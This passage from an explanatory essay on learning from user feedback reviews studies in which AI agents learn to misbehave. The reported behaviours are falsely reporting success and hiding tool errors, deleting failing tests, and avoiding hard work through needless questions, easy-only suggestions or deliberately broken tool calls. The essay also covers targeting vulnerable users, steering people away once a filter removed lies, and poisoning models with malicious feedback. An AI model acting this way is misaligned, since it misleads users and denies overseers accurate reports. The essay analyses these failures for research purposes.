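The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted harm, but not how often it would in a real product. Williams and colleagues designed the vulnerable users to reward harmful answers, and the text the chatbot read contained clues to their vulnerability. Real people are less consistent. Each therapy conversation was also a single exchange, so users had no chance to change their minds about the advice.

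Real reactions are also much rarer. If 2% of a chatbot's users were vulnerable and, as at Meta, 0.1% of messages received a heart, vulnerable users would supply about 20 hearts per million messages. A small product might never collect enough for its model to learn the pattern, but one with a billion messages would have about 20,000.

Model size is a weaker reason to dismiss the result. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards. A more capable model should be better at recognizing different kinds of users, but it might also be harder to push away from its safety training, so the net effect is uncertain.

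A direct test of targeting would require training a model repeatedly on real people's reactions, then examining the effects on vulnerable users separately. Williams and colleagues say this would be expensive and could be unethical. They point to a study with paid human annotators that found related effects in less serious situations, but such a study provides little evidence about targeting because the model usually can't identify individual annotators. The live results from Meta and OpenAI show that user reactions can shift a model's general tone, but not that the model learns to target vulnerable users.

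I therefore think the 2% figure is an example of how no majority is automatically large enough to protect the rest, rather than an estimate of how many vulnerable users a product can have before something goes wrong.

### Deliberately false feedback

Some users may reward bad answers on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines attackers who can only write prompts and rate the model's answers, as any user can. It reports that a small amount of malicious feedback is enough to make a model adopt false claims and repeat them to other users.

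A small share of the data can be enough to steer what a model learns about a topic, because most of the data is about something else. A company might collect a million reactions in a month, of which ten concern an obscure software library. Twenty false reactions about that library would be a negligible part of the total, but they would make up two thirds of that month's reactions about the library.

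Han and colleagues at Meta describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial". They tried removing unsafe examples from the reward model's data with a lightweight classifier, but this only slightly reduced the model's bias against justified refusals. They ultimately left adversarial examples in and relied on the separate safety reward to limit the damage. The safety reward may work against requests for dangerous content, though it is less likely to catch a false but harmless-looking claim about a software library.

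Signals from real work are somewhat harder to fake than ratings, because an attacker has to produce a believable session and perhaps keep the code for a while. But a company that records only acceptances can't tell whether the attacker deleted the code a minute later.

### What reweighting can and can't fix

The simplest correction for heavy users is to count each person equally. In the opening example, each signal from a heavy user would get a weight of 1/20. The five heavy users would then have 5% of the influence instead of 51%, and version A would win by 59.5% to 50.5%.

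Weighting the signals this way loses information. If they are otherwise independent, the 195 weighted signals contain only about as much as 105 unweighted ones, because the company has largely discounted 100 of them. Equal weights also limit what an attacker can do with one account, but they give him a reason to open more.

A company can correct for habits in a similar way by comparing each reaction with what that user normally does. If Ana usually accepts half of all suggestions and Ben accepts a tenth, an acceptance could count as +0.5 from Ana and +0.9 from Ben, and a rejection as −0.5 and −0.1. Each user's scores then average zero. But if Ben rejects so many suggestions because the model is bad at his programming language, this correction removes the evidence of that problem too.

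A company can also give more weight to reactions from groups that react less often. If it knows that satisfied novices react to 1% of answers and satisfied experts to 0.1%, it can count each expert reaction ten times as much. This becomes unstable at very low rates. A single click may stand for 10,000 answers, so one accidental click or dishonest user can change the result.

When a group leaves no signal, there is no data to give more weight to. Suppose half of an agent's users work for companies that block data collection, and the other half keep 60% of the agent's edits. The share of edits kept across all users could be anywhere from 30%, if the unseen half keeps nothing, to 80%, if it keeps everything. Collecting more data from the visible half wouldn't narrow that range.

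The company can assume that the missing users resemble visible users who use the same language and do similar tasks, and give those visible users extra weight. This may well be better than ignoring the missing group. But people whose employers restrict data sharing may also have stricter reviewers and less freedom to accept whatever the agent proposes. The company can't test its assumption with the visible users' data alone. It would need some evidence from the missing group, for example from business customers who agree to share a sample of their sessions.

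Counting people equally would not have solved the problem in the therapy experiment either. Vulnerable users made up 2% of the population there, and the chatbot would still be rewarded for targeting them if they had exactly 2% of the influence. The problem arises because of what these users reward and because the chatbot can recognize them.

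## Do agents learn to ask too few questions, or too many?

A coding agent that isn't sure what the user wants can guess or ask. The company can score a guess by how the user reacts to the edit, but a question produces no edit to accept or reject, so the company has to decide how to score it. Depending on that decision, the agent can learn to ask too many questions or too few.

### What a question is worth

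Suppose an accepted edit scores +1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0. An edit with a 40% chance of acceptance then scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so the agent does better by asking.

Now suppose the company subtracts 0.3 from the agent's reward for each question because questions interrupt the user. Asking then gives a reward of −0.3, so the agent does better by guessing, even though users will reject most of its guesses.

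Both rewards leave out what happens after the user answers. If the answer raises the chance of acceptance to 80%, the next edit earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. If the company also credits the question with that result, asking is worth 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and the agent does better by asking again.

The table shows the better choice under each reward for this task and two others.

| Chance of acceptance now | After an answer | Question scores 0 | Question costs 0.3 | Question costs 0.3 but gets credit for the next edit |
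|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | Ask | Guess | Ask |
| 40% | 40% | Ask | Guess | Guess |
| 70% | 95% | Guess | Guess | Ask |

If a question earns credit when the next edit is accepted, the agent increases its expected reward by asking whenever the answer would raise the chance of acceptance by more than 15 percentage points. Without that credit, its choice depends only on how risky the edit is, so it may ask a pointless question about a hard task and skip a useful one about an easier task. Changing the penalty for asking changes how often the agent asks, but doesn't make it choose more useful questions.

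### How Composer learned to ask instead of edit

Composer's habit of asking questions instead of making risky edits, mentioned earlier, is a real case of a reward that favoured asking. Jackson and colleagues explain that part of the reward came from the model's edits, and that the model couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write.

Cursor wanted some of this behaviour, since an agent should ask about an ambiguous request and shouldn't edit too eagerly. But the incentive to ask never reversed, because of what Jackson and colleagues call a "quirk" in the reward. In the first example above, the incentive reverses once an edit's chance of acceptance passes 50%. Cursor doesn't explain the quirk, but a reward that only penalized bad edits would have this effect. If an accepted edit scored 0 and a rejected one −1, even an edit with a 90% chance of acceptance would average −0.1, so asking would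 still be better.

Jackson and colleagues say editing rates would have fallen sharply if Cursor had left the problem alone. Changing the reward stabilized the rate. User reactions alone might have revealed the problem less clearly than Cursor's monitoring did, because a user who patiently answers an unnecessary question looks much like one who answers a useful one.

Cursor published a chart of the editing rate, but not the reward formula or the correction. It also didn't say how many of the extra questions were useful. The incident is good evidence that an agent trained on a live reward can learn to avoid work by asking questions, but it doesn't show how much this harmed users.

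### Why raters tend to prefer a guess

Most research on clarifying questions has found that language models ask too few. One possible cause is that people who compare responses for training usually see only the model's next message, so a complete answer looks more helpful than a question, even if the answer rests on a wrong assumption.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) tested a way around this in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. Suppose two people ask the same question about football, one meaning soccer and the other American football. A direct answer that assumes a single meaning satisfies at most one of them. A clarifying question satisfies neither at first but could lead to the right answer for both. Zhang and colleagues therefore simulated each user's reply and the model's next answer, then ranked the original responses by how many users ended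 up with the answer they expected. If a question and a direct answer tied, the direct answer ranked higher, which discouraged needless questions.

They first applied this to three small models that always asked a question. Training on the two-turn rankings raised the models' scores for matching users' expected answers by 5.0 to 6.9 points out of 100. Training with an existing reward model that judged only the next message changed the scores by between −0.6 and +2.4 points. Looking ahead may not explain the whole gap, because the existing reward model had learned from general conversations, while the two-turn rankings came from the same kind of factual questions as the test.

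Deciding when to ask was harder. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer learned to ask in 56% of cases. In 53.7% of cases, its choice matched human judgments of whether the question was ambiguous, compared with 52.1% for asking at random equally often.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, looked for the effect of preference training more directly. They had language models write the expert's next message in conversations involving teachers, emotional supporters and people collecting for charity. The models' messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the humans' to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or a simple acknowledgment.

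They then trained a small model on preferences and tested it at ten points during training. The model agreed less and less with humans about when to use each of these. In the training data, 13.8% of preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones.

That dataset was synthetic, so it isn't direct evidence of what people prefer, although Shaikh and colleagues found a similar decline in models trained on human feedback. The results also don't clearly show that preference training made clarifying questions rarer. In the emotional-support conversations, the small model asked them in 0.5% of its messages before this training and 0.9% after, a difference well within the margin of error. Humans asked them in about 3% of their messages. Follow-up questions did become less common, as they did when Meta trained its chatbot to earn hearts.

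### Silent assumptions and uninterrupted work

Some measures of agent performance penalize questions more than a human rater would. If a company counts only tasks that the agent completes after a single message, a question always counts as a failure, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average.

Rewarding uninterrupted work has a similar effect. Anthropic measures how long Claude Code works before stopping. If a company used that measure as a reward, an agent could improve its score by making an assumption instead of stopping to ask.

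The problem is worse when users don't notice wrong assumptions. Suppose the 40% and 80% in the first example are the chances that an edit is right, and users accept every right edit but notice only a fraction *n* of the wrong ones. With the 0.3 charge and credit for the next edit, the average rewards are

guess: 1 − 1.2*n*

ask first: 0.7 − 0.4*n*

Asking earns a higher reward than guessing only if users notice more than 37.5% of wrong edits (*n* > 0.375). If they notice a quarter, guessing earns a reward of 0.7 and asking earns 0.6, even though asking would double the chance of getting the edit right. Having the agent look one turn further ahead doesn't help much if the user never discovers the mistake.

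Unstated requirements are often easy to miss. In one case from *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026), a user reports that a program wrongly removes spaces when importing tab-separated files. The request doesn't say that comma-separated imports must stay the same. An agent that changes both might appear to have fixed the bug.

Zhou and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on 163 such tasks, using six models in total. The agents solved 31.5% on average, and in 24.5% to 46.0% of runs the main problem was that they failed to work out unstated requirements. The agents worked alone, so the study shows how wrong assumptions hurt performance but not whether the agents would have asked questions if they could. They could also have inferred some of the missing requirements from the existing code.

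### What coding agents do when they can ask

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents ask for missing details, using 500 real software issues. One language model removed much of the detail from each issue, and another played a user who knew the full version. Without instructions to ask questions, the agents almost never did.

Prompting helped some models judge when to ask, but it made others ask indiscriminately or had no effect on them. When told it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the incomplete issues and asked unnecessary questions about 8% of the complete ones. Telling it that questions were critical to success reduced these rates to 18% and 3%. The same instruction made Llama 3.1 70B ask about 93% of the complete issues, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any instruction.

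Newer models had similar problems on a harder test. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 programming and database query tasks, each with three to five gaps or contradictions that an agent couldn't resolve by itself. Many became apparent only after the agent had started work. The agent could ask a simulated human, who gave the missing information if the question was about one of the gaps. The table shows the programming results, where a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

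| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that concerned a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The drop in solved tasks makes the agents' behaviour look worse than it was, because a single unresolved gap was enough to fail a task. An agent with an 80% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four only 41% of the time. The last two columns are more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two thirds of the gaps, yet almost three quarters of its questions were about something else. It asked too few useful questions and too many useless ones, though some of the latter may have been sensible, since only questions about the planted gaps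 counted as useful.

Agents also didn't always ask a question when they noticed a gap. In 45% of the cases that Trinh and colleagues classified as alignment failures, Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

The latest models do much better when they are explicitly told to clarify first. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) based 100 tasks on freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. Agents questioned a simulated client before building the software, then took a separate test of how well they understood the requirements. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on the test and delivered working software for 67% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0% and delivered working software for 63%.

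This suggests that current agents can gather requirements fairly well, so when they fail to ask, the reason may often be habit. But Li and colleagues told the agents to ask, so the results don't show whether the same agents would ask in ordinary use. The study also didn't measure how many questions were unnecessary.

These tests also don't show that user signals made agents reluctant to ask. Trinh and colleagues attribute the reluctance to training that rewards task completion and human preferences, because neither reward penalizes an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not compare models trained with and without those rewards.

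### Rewards that look several turns ahead

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with a reward that depends on how the rest of the conversation goes. For each possible response, they simulated the next few turns with another language model playing the user. The reward combined success at the task, a penalty for the amount of text the user had to read and write, and a language model's rating of how interactive the conversation was.

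In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One response immediately gives code that also converts the text to lowercase and removes common words, which the user didn't request. Another asks about the user's preferences first. A reward for helpfulness scored the immediate code higher. A reward for correctness gave both responses zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When responses were scored by looking two or three turns ahead, the question did much better, because the user's answers led to code that passed every test.

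On a set of programming problems, this training raised the share of code that passed its tests from 9.3% to 13.0%, while telling the original model to ask questions raised it to 11.0%. Some of the extra questions may have come from the reward for interactivity. But on a document-editing task, the same combination of rewards worked less well without the simulated future turns, so simulating them seems to have helped too.

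Trinh and colleagues used a simpler reward. Their model received 0.3 for a question about a real gap and −0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. If a question has a chance *u* of being useful, its average reward is

0.3*u* − 0.1(1 − *u*) = 0.4*u* − 0.1

This is positive when *u* is above 25%, the same threshold as in Cursor's simplified reward for Tab. The model also received a reward at the end of each task based on the share of gaps it had found, which made less certain questions worth asking. After training on 120 tasks, a 32-billion-parameter model found more of the gaps in new tasks, wasted fewer questions and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions about software, and vice versa.

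A company would struggle to use this reward in live sessions. Trinh and colleagues knew which questions were useful because they had planted the gaps themselves. With real users, a company would have to infer whether a question was useful from later events, such as whether the user kept the code, and many other things affect those events.

### Unnecessary questions do cost users time

A company may be right to penalize questions. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write documents with one of three assistants: the original model, the same model with instructions to ask questions, or the trained model. People using the trained model spent 10.4% less time than those using the original, and 15.6% less than those using the model with instructions. The instructions alone therefore made people about 6% slower. One person complained that the model with instructions "asked me the same questions over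 and over."

The trained model also asked people to repeat themselves at times. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on about 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, and on about 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. If one request in ten were ambiguous, the training would add about four useful questions and 16 needless ones per 100 requests. The extra questions could still be worthwhile if a wrong guess wastes an afternoon, but probably not if the user can correct it in seconds.

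How much a question delays the work also depends on when the agent asks it. A developer at her desk can answer in a few seconds, but an agent working overnight may have to wait until morning. A fixed penalty per question can't suit both situations.

Asking early can avoid some of the delay. In the freelance conversations that Li and colleagues studied, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the original request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. But an agent can't ask about problems it hasn't found. When Trinh and colleagues prevented Opus 4.6 from inspecting the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The Claude Sonnet models that Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested sensibly read the code first, then asked only about what they couldn't find there.

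An agent can also make a provisional choice and state its assumption in its summary, so that the user can correct it without holding up the work. But a reward based on acceptance would discourage the agent from stating the assumption. In the earlier example, if doing so raised the share of wrong edits that users notice from 25% to 100%, the average reward for guessing would fall from 0.7 to −0.2.

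## Do agents learn to overstate their success?

A reward based on acceptance can discourage an agent from stating its assumptions, and it can also discourage the agent from reporting failures. A coding agent may run dozens of commands and then show the user the changed code and a short summary. If a command failed, the user may not know unless the agent mentions it.

A user can only judge what she sees, so an agent can get a better assessment by doing better work or by making the same work look better. Theory and experiments with small models explain how training can favour the second. It is much harder to establish why a particular commercial agent overstates its success.

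### How hiding an error can pay

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when people judge an AI system after seeing only part of what it did, which is called partial observability. For example, ChatGPT's users could rate an answer without seeing the web pages the chatbot had read.

In the paper's model, a person compares two sessions by reading their logs and tends to choose the one that seems better. She doesn't know exactly what happened, so she averages over the possibilities:

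apparent value = Σ (probability she gives to a possibility × its true value)

Training that takes her choices at face value maximizes this apparent value instead of the true one.

In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. It earns 1 point for the driver and another 10 for CUDA, but loses 5 if the CUDA installation fails. The agent can suppress error messages so that a failure doesn't appear in the log. The user dislikes this, so the agent loses, say, 1 point more for a hidden failure than for a visible one.

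Suppose the installation works half the time. If the agent logs errors, success is worth 11 and failure −4, for an average of 3.5. If it suppresses them, success is still worth 11 but failure is worth −5, so the average falls to 3.

After a suppressed failure, however, the user sees only a log showing that the driver works. She can't tell whether the agent hid a failure, worth −5, or stopped after installing the driver, worth 1. If she considers these equally likely, she would value the session at −2, which is better than the −4 she would give a visible failure. Suppressing errors therefore appears to be worth 4.5 on average, so training favours it.

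Moderate suspicion doesn't solve the problem, because logging errors looks better only when the user is more than 83% sure that the missing message means a hidden failure. In general, the threshold is 5/(5 + *r*), where *r* is the extra penalty for hiding a failure. Raising that penalty from 1 point to 20 would lower the threshold to 20%.

The same incentive can arise with implicit signals. Suppose a coding agent gets a reward of +1 when the user accepts its work and −1 when she rejects it. It has finished most of a task, but one feature still doesn't work. If it admits this, she accepts the work 40% of the time, so the average reward is −0.2. If it claims that everything works, she accepts unless she discovers the fault, which she does with probability *n*, so the average reward is 1 − 2*n*. The false claim therefore earns a higher average reward if she discovers fewer than 60% of such faults.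 If the reward for a discovered false claim were −3 instead of −1, this threshold would fall to 30%.

### Inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues distinguish two ways training can go wrong, both defined by comparison with the best possible behaviour. In *deceptive inflation*, the agent's work looks better to users than it would under the best behaviour, and they overestimate it by more on average. Suppressing the CUDA errors is an example. The definition depends on users' errors and the agent's apparent performance, so it applies whether or not the agent has anything like an intention to deceive.

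In *overjustification*, users underestimate the agent's work by less, but the work becomes less valuable. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going over last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

In another example, the user's expectations can lead to either problem. An agent has installed the programming language Python and can now add NumPy, a library for numerical work. It can skip NumPy, install it with a setting that prints a message only on failure, or install it with a long log that the user would rather not see. A successful installation is worth 5 points, or 4 with the long log, and a failure loses 1. The installation works half the time. A trusting user is 90% sure that silence means success, while a sceptical user is only 10% sure. The table shows the average values, leaving out the value of Python itself.

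| Agent's choice | True value | Apparent value to a trusting user | Apparent value to a sceptical user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install it, silent on success | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install it with a long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The trusting user will probably assume that the installation worked, so her verdicts favour skipping it. The sceptical user's verdicts favour the long log, and neither user's favour the silent installation, which is best.

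Lang and colleagues prove that, if the same events always produce the same log, at least one of the two distortions must occur whenever training selects a worse behaviour over the best one. The gap between a behaviour's apparent and true value equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. A behaviour that looks better than the best one but is worse has a larger gap, so its average overestimate must be larger or its average underestimate smaller.

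Developers who know what a user believes when she reads each log can try to correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed. The correction produced the best behaviour in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent still suppressed errors. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppresses errors, so nobody could tell from the user's choices how she valued each method. A company would also struggle to find out what each of its users believes.

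In these deliberately simple examples, the user's log depends only on what happened. But a real coding agent usually writes its own summary, so it can mislead the user by describing a failure as a success, even if it doesn't suppress any error messages.

### A booking that never happened

Williams and colleagues, whose therapy chatbot learned to target vulnerable users, also trained an assistant to book flights, hotels, restaurants and events. Its booking tool returned an error in every conversation. The simulated user saw the assistant's messages but not the tool's output, and the instructions for rating those messages included the sentence "The user doesn't like errors."

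Before this training, the assistant almost always behaved properly. Afterwards, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it acted as if it had never tried to book, for example by asking for more information. It also questioned the trip itself, asking things like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

The experiment made deception unusually easy to learn. The assistant's instructions said that the user wouldn't know about an error unless the assistant mentioned it. But they also prohibited giving ticket details that didn't come from a successful tool call, so making up a booking violated them.

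The conversations were also short, so they ended before any simulated user would have travelled and found a booking missing. Real users would eventually find out, but usually too late to affect a reward based on feedback from the first hour.

### What happened when a filter removed the lies

Williams and colleagues next used GPT-4o-mini, another language model, as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The judge could see the failed tool calls, and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception.

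The filter stopped the assistant from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking at all. In one conversation, a user planning a trip to Bali said she was worried about mischievous monkeys at the temples, and the flight search then failed. When the researchers had the assistant write out its reasoning, the version trained without the filter wrote that mentioning the error was "not helpful", while the version trained with it wrote that it would address her worry about the monkeys and encourage her to consider other dates or destinations.

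Suppose users give an average rating of 9 when the assistant falsely claims to have made a booking, 6 when it distracts them and 3 when it admits that the tool failed. If a filter removes the false claims, distraction becomes the highest-rated option left. The assistant would learn to admit the failure only if the filter also caught most distractions, or if admissions earned a higher reward.

Distractions are hard for a judge to catch because each one can look harmless. Asking about the weather in New York may be helpful, and is misleading only because the assistant has just failed to book the flight. Williams and colleagues found that problematic behaviour was still common in the booking conversations that passed the filter. The filter removed much more of this behaviour from the therapy and political conversations, where the harm was more obvious.

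They tried several versions of the filter, including one with a long list of principles, one with a five-point scale of harm, and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. None was clearly best. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but a drop in detected lies doesn't mean that an agent has become more honest.

### A study with human judges, and its problems

The booking experiment used simulated users. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also made models better at misleading real people. Later work has cast serious doubt on the study's results, but its design shows how researchers can measure whether answers are correct separately from whether they seem correct to people.

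Wen and colleagues used two tasks for which they already had reliable answers. In the first, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on tests they wrote. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after the training.

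For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

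| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs they approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training. In all three cases, approval rose much more than correctness, which barely changed. In the first row, where each question had only two possible answers, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

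The evaluators worked at least as hard on programs written after the training, spending 558 seconds on average compared with 540. Wen and colleagues found that these programs were harder to read, and that some incorrect ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. On the questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often when arguing for wrong answers.

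Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, and could explain a significant part of the results. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims.

The table is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much ordinary training misleads people. Chandna and colleagues corrected only one experiment, so the others are unconfirmed, not refuted. They also don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. In fact, Carroll was one of the two lead researchers on the booking experiment.

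The figures from before training probably depend less on the bugs. They suggest that evaluators under time pressure already approved 30% to 47% of the wrong outputs in the last column. A reward based on such verdicts would often favour wrong answers, even if the corrected experiment didn't show the model learning to exploit this.

### Do stronger models do this too?

The models in these experiments were small, but Lang and colleagues point to some evidence from a larger one, OpenAI's o1. In documentation published with o1 in 2024, OpenAI reported that the model sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information or left out important information.

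A more recent example is Claude Opus 4.6, which in Trinh and colleagues' tests sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. Unless an agent also writes this in its final message, a user who doesn't read the reasoning may assume the work is finished.

This isn't quite the same as claiming a false success. An agent might submit partial work because the task requires it to submit something. The tests show that an agent can submit work even when its reasoning contains information about a failure, but they don't show which kind of training led to this behaviour.

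### Which reward taught the agent to overstate?

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues distinguish between rewards based on human preferences, the judgments of other AI models, and automated checks such as software tests. Each could lead an agent to overstate its success in a different way.

If the reward comes from users' reactions, the agent's summary can affect it directly. A confident claim that "everything works" may persuade a user to accept the edit and end the session. An AI judge may see more of the session than the user does, but Wang and colleagues warn that it has its own blind spots, which the agent can learn to exploit by concealing errors.

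When automated tests determine the reward, the wording of the agent's summary usually has no effect on it, but the agent can interfere with the tests. Suppose the reward is the share of tests that pass, and 18 out of 20 do. The agent could raise its score from 90% to 100% by fixing the two faults or by deleting the two failing tests. If it deleted them, it could truthfully report that all tests pass, and the user would be as misled as by a false report. Wang and colleagues list rewriting tests and exploiting logs among the ways agents can cheat.

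We therefore can't tell from a false report where the agent learned to make it. Many agents also train on several rewards. Cursor, for example, trained Composer mainly in simulated sessions but also used the reactions of live users. If Composer overstated its success, it could have learned to do so in either stage.

An agent might even learn to mislead users in ordinary conversation and then do the same when coding. Williams and colleagues trained another chatbot, again using simulated reactions, to advise users on risky choices, such as whether to try gambling. When they tested it as a booking assistant, it also lied about bookings, although it had never trained on that task.

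The booking experiment is the clearest evidence here that user ratings can cause false reports, because the researchers trained the assistant on those ratings and observed the change. But the ratings came from simulated users who disliked errors, and Wen and colleagues' programming model never trained on human verdicts. None of these experiments used implicit signals from people working with a coding agent.

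A company could test this by training two copies of an agent on users' reactions. The first copy's users would see only its summaries, while the second copy's users would also see the results of its commands and tests. If partial observability were the cause, the first copy should learn to make more false claims than the second. The company would have to check those claims against its own records of what each agent did rather than rely on users' reactions, which the agents would have learned to influence.

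## Do agents learn to choose easy work?

An agent can also look more successful, without reporting anything false, by attempting only work that is likely to go well. Many user signals are rates, such as the acceptance rate or the share of review comments that developers act on. An agent can raise such a rate by avoiding hard cases so that they aren't counted in the denominator, much as the product team did by hiding its weakest suggestions.

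### A higher rate with fewer successes

Suppose a coding assistant has 100 chances to suggest something. The user would accept 60% of its suggestions in the 50 easy cases and 10% in the 50 hard ones. If the assistant makes all 100 suggestions, she accepts 30 easy ones and 5 hard ones, a rate of 35%. If it makes only the easy suggestions, the rate rises to 60%, but she loses the five hard suggestions she would have accepted.

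Codeium's *Why You Should Not Trust All the Numbers You See* gives an extreme example. The company could have raised its coding assistant's acceptance rate to nearly 100% by having it suggest only semicolons at the ends of lines in Java.

### When holding back helps the user

Losing five successes may be worthwhile, because the user avoids reading 45 bad suggestions. Suppose each rejected suggestion takes her 5 seconds and each accepted easy one saves her 20. The easy suggestions then save her a net 30 × 20 − 20 × 5 = 500 seconds.

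Hiding the hard suggestions raises the acceptance rate from 35% to 60%, whether or not this helps the user. If an accepted hard suggestion also saves 20 seconds, their total value is 5 × 20 − 45 × 5 = −125 seconds, and the assistant should hide them. If it saves five minutes, their total value is 5 × 300 − 45 × 5 = 1,275 seconds, and hiding them removes most of the assistant's usefulness.

In general, if an accepted suggestion saves *V* seconds and a rejected one costs *C*, showing it helps when the chance of acceptance, *p*, satisfies

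*p* > *C* / (*V* + *C*)

The threshold for showing a suggestion is a 20% chance of acceptance if it would save 20 seconds, and a 1.6% chance if it would save five minutes. A fixed threshold, like the 25% in Cursor's simplified reward for Tab, would hide hard suggestions of both kinds.

Researchers tested a filter based on predicted acceptance using records of about 168,000 Copilot suggestions shown to 535 programmers. They calculated that it could hide 25% of the suggestions, 95% of which the programmers would have rejected, and raise the acceptance rate by 7.2%. At that accuracy, the filter hides 19 suggestions that programmers would reject for every one they would accept. If each rejection takes 5 seconds, this saves time unless the hidden suggestions they would have accepted would each have saved more than 95 seconds on average. GitHub later put a minimal version of the filter into Copilot.

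The Copilot researchers also considered using predicted acceptance to choose between suggestions, and found that it favoured partial completions over complete code. For example, a user might accept a whole ten-line function 30% of the time but accept its first line alone 60% of the time. Choosing by acceptance would then favour the single line, even though the user would accept an average of 0.6 lines instead of 3.

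### Counting openings instead of suggestions

One remedy is to divide by something the assistant can't change. In Codeium's *The Golden Metrics*, the company proposes measuring the accepted characters per opening:

attempt rate × feedback rate × acceptance rate × characters per accepted suggestion

The attempt rate is the share of openings in which the assistant tries to suggest something, and the feedback rate is the share of those attempts that reach the user. Suppose an accepted suggestion contains 20 characters in the easy openings above and 200 in the hard ones. Making every suggestion then yields 16 accepted characters per opening, while making only the easy ones yields 6.

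This measure also counts suggestions that arrive too late. Codeium tested a model with 60% more weights than its predecessor and found that users accepted a clearly higher share of its suggestions. But the model was slower, so users more often typed something else before a suggestion appeared, and the acceptance rate excluded these cases. The larger model did worse per opening until Codeium made it faster.

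Codeium also reports that about a third of openings fall in the middle of a line, where users accept fewer suggestions. Its assistant supplied 0.30 characters per opening there, compared with 1.78 at the ends of lines. In an undated marketing post, the company accuses its competitors of skipping mid-line suggestions to protect their acceptance rates. The accusation comes from a rival, but the gap between the two figures shows how skipping those suggestions could keep acceptance rates up.

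Codeium's claim that nobody can game the new measure seems too strong. Like GitHub's character count, the measure favours wordy code. Rejected suggestions also don't lower the score, so it would favour showing hard suggestions even when they waste the user's time. Codeium itself was willing to accept a slightly lower score for a much higher acceptance rate, because developers enjoy accepting suggestions and judge the tool partly by how often they do.

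### How broken tool calls became an escape

When training Composer, Cursor originally discarded examples that contained an invalid tool call. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received the negative reward.

In the simple policy gradient described earlier, discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0, so a broken call is treated the same as a question that scores 0. If success earns +1 and failure −1, that 0 is higher than the expected reward for an honest attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success (−0.6), but lower than for one with an 80% chance (+0.6).

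Training can teach this habit without directly rewarding broken calls. Each failed attempt makes valid calls less likely on similar tasks. Because the probabilities of all possible actions add to 1, the alternatives, including broken calls, become more likely. Jackson and colleagues write that the model broke its calls "deliberately", but this mechanism doesn't require a plan.

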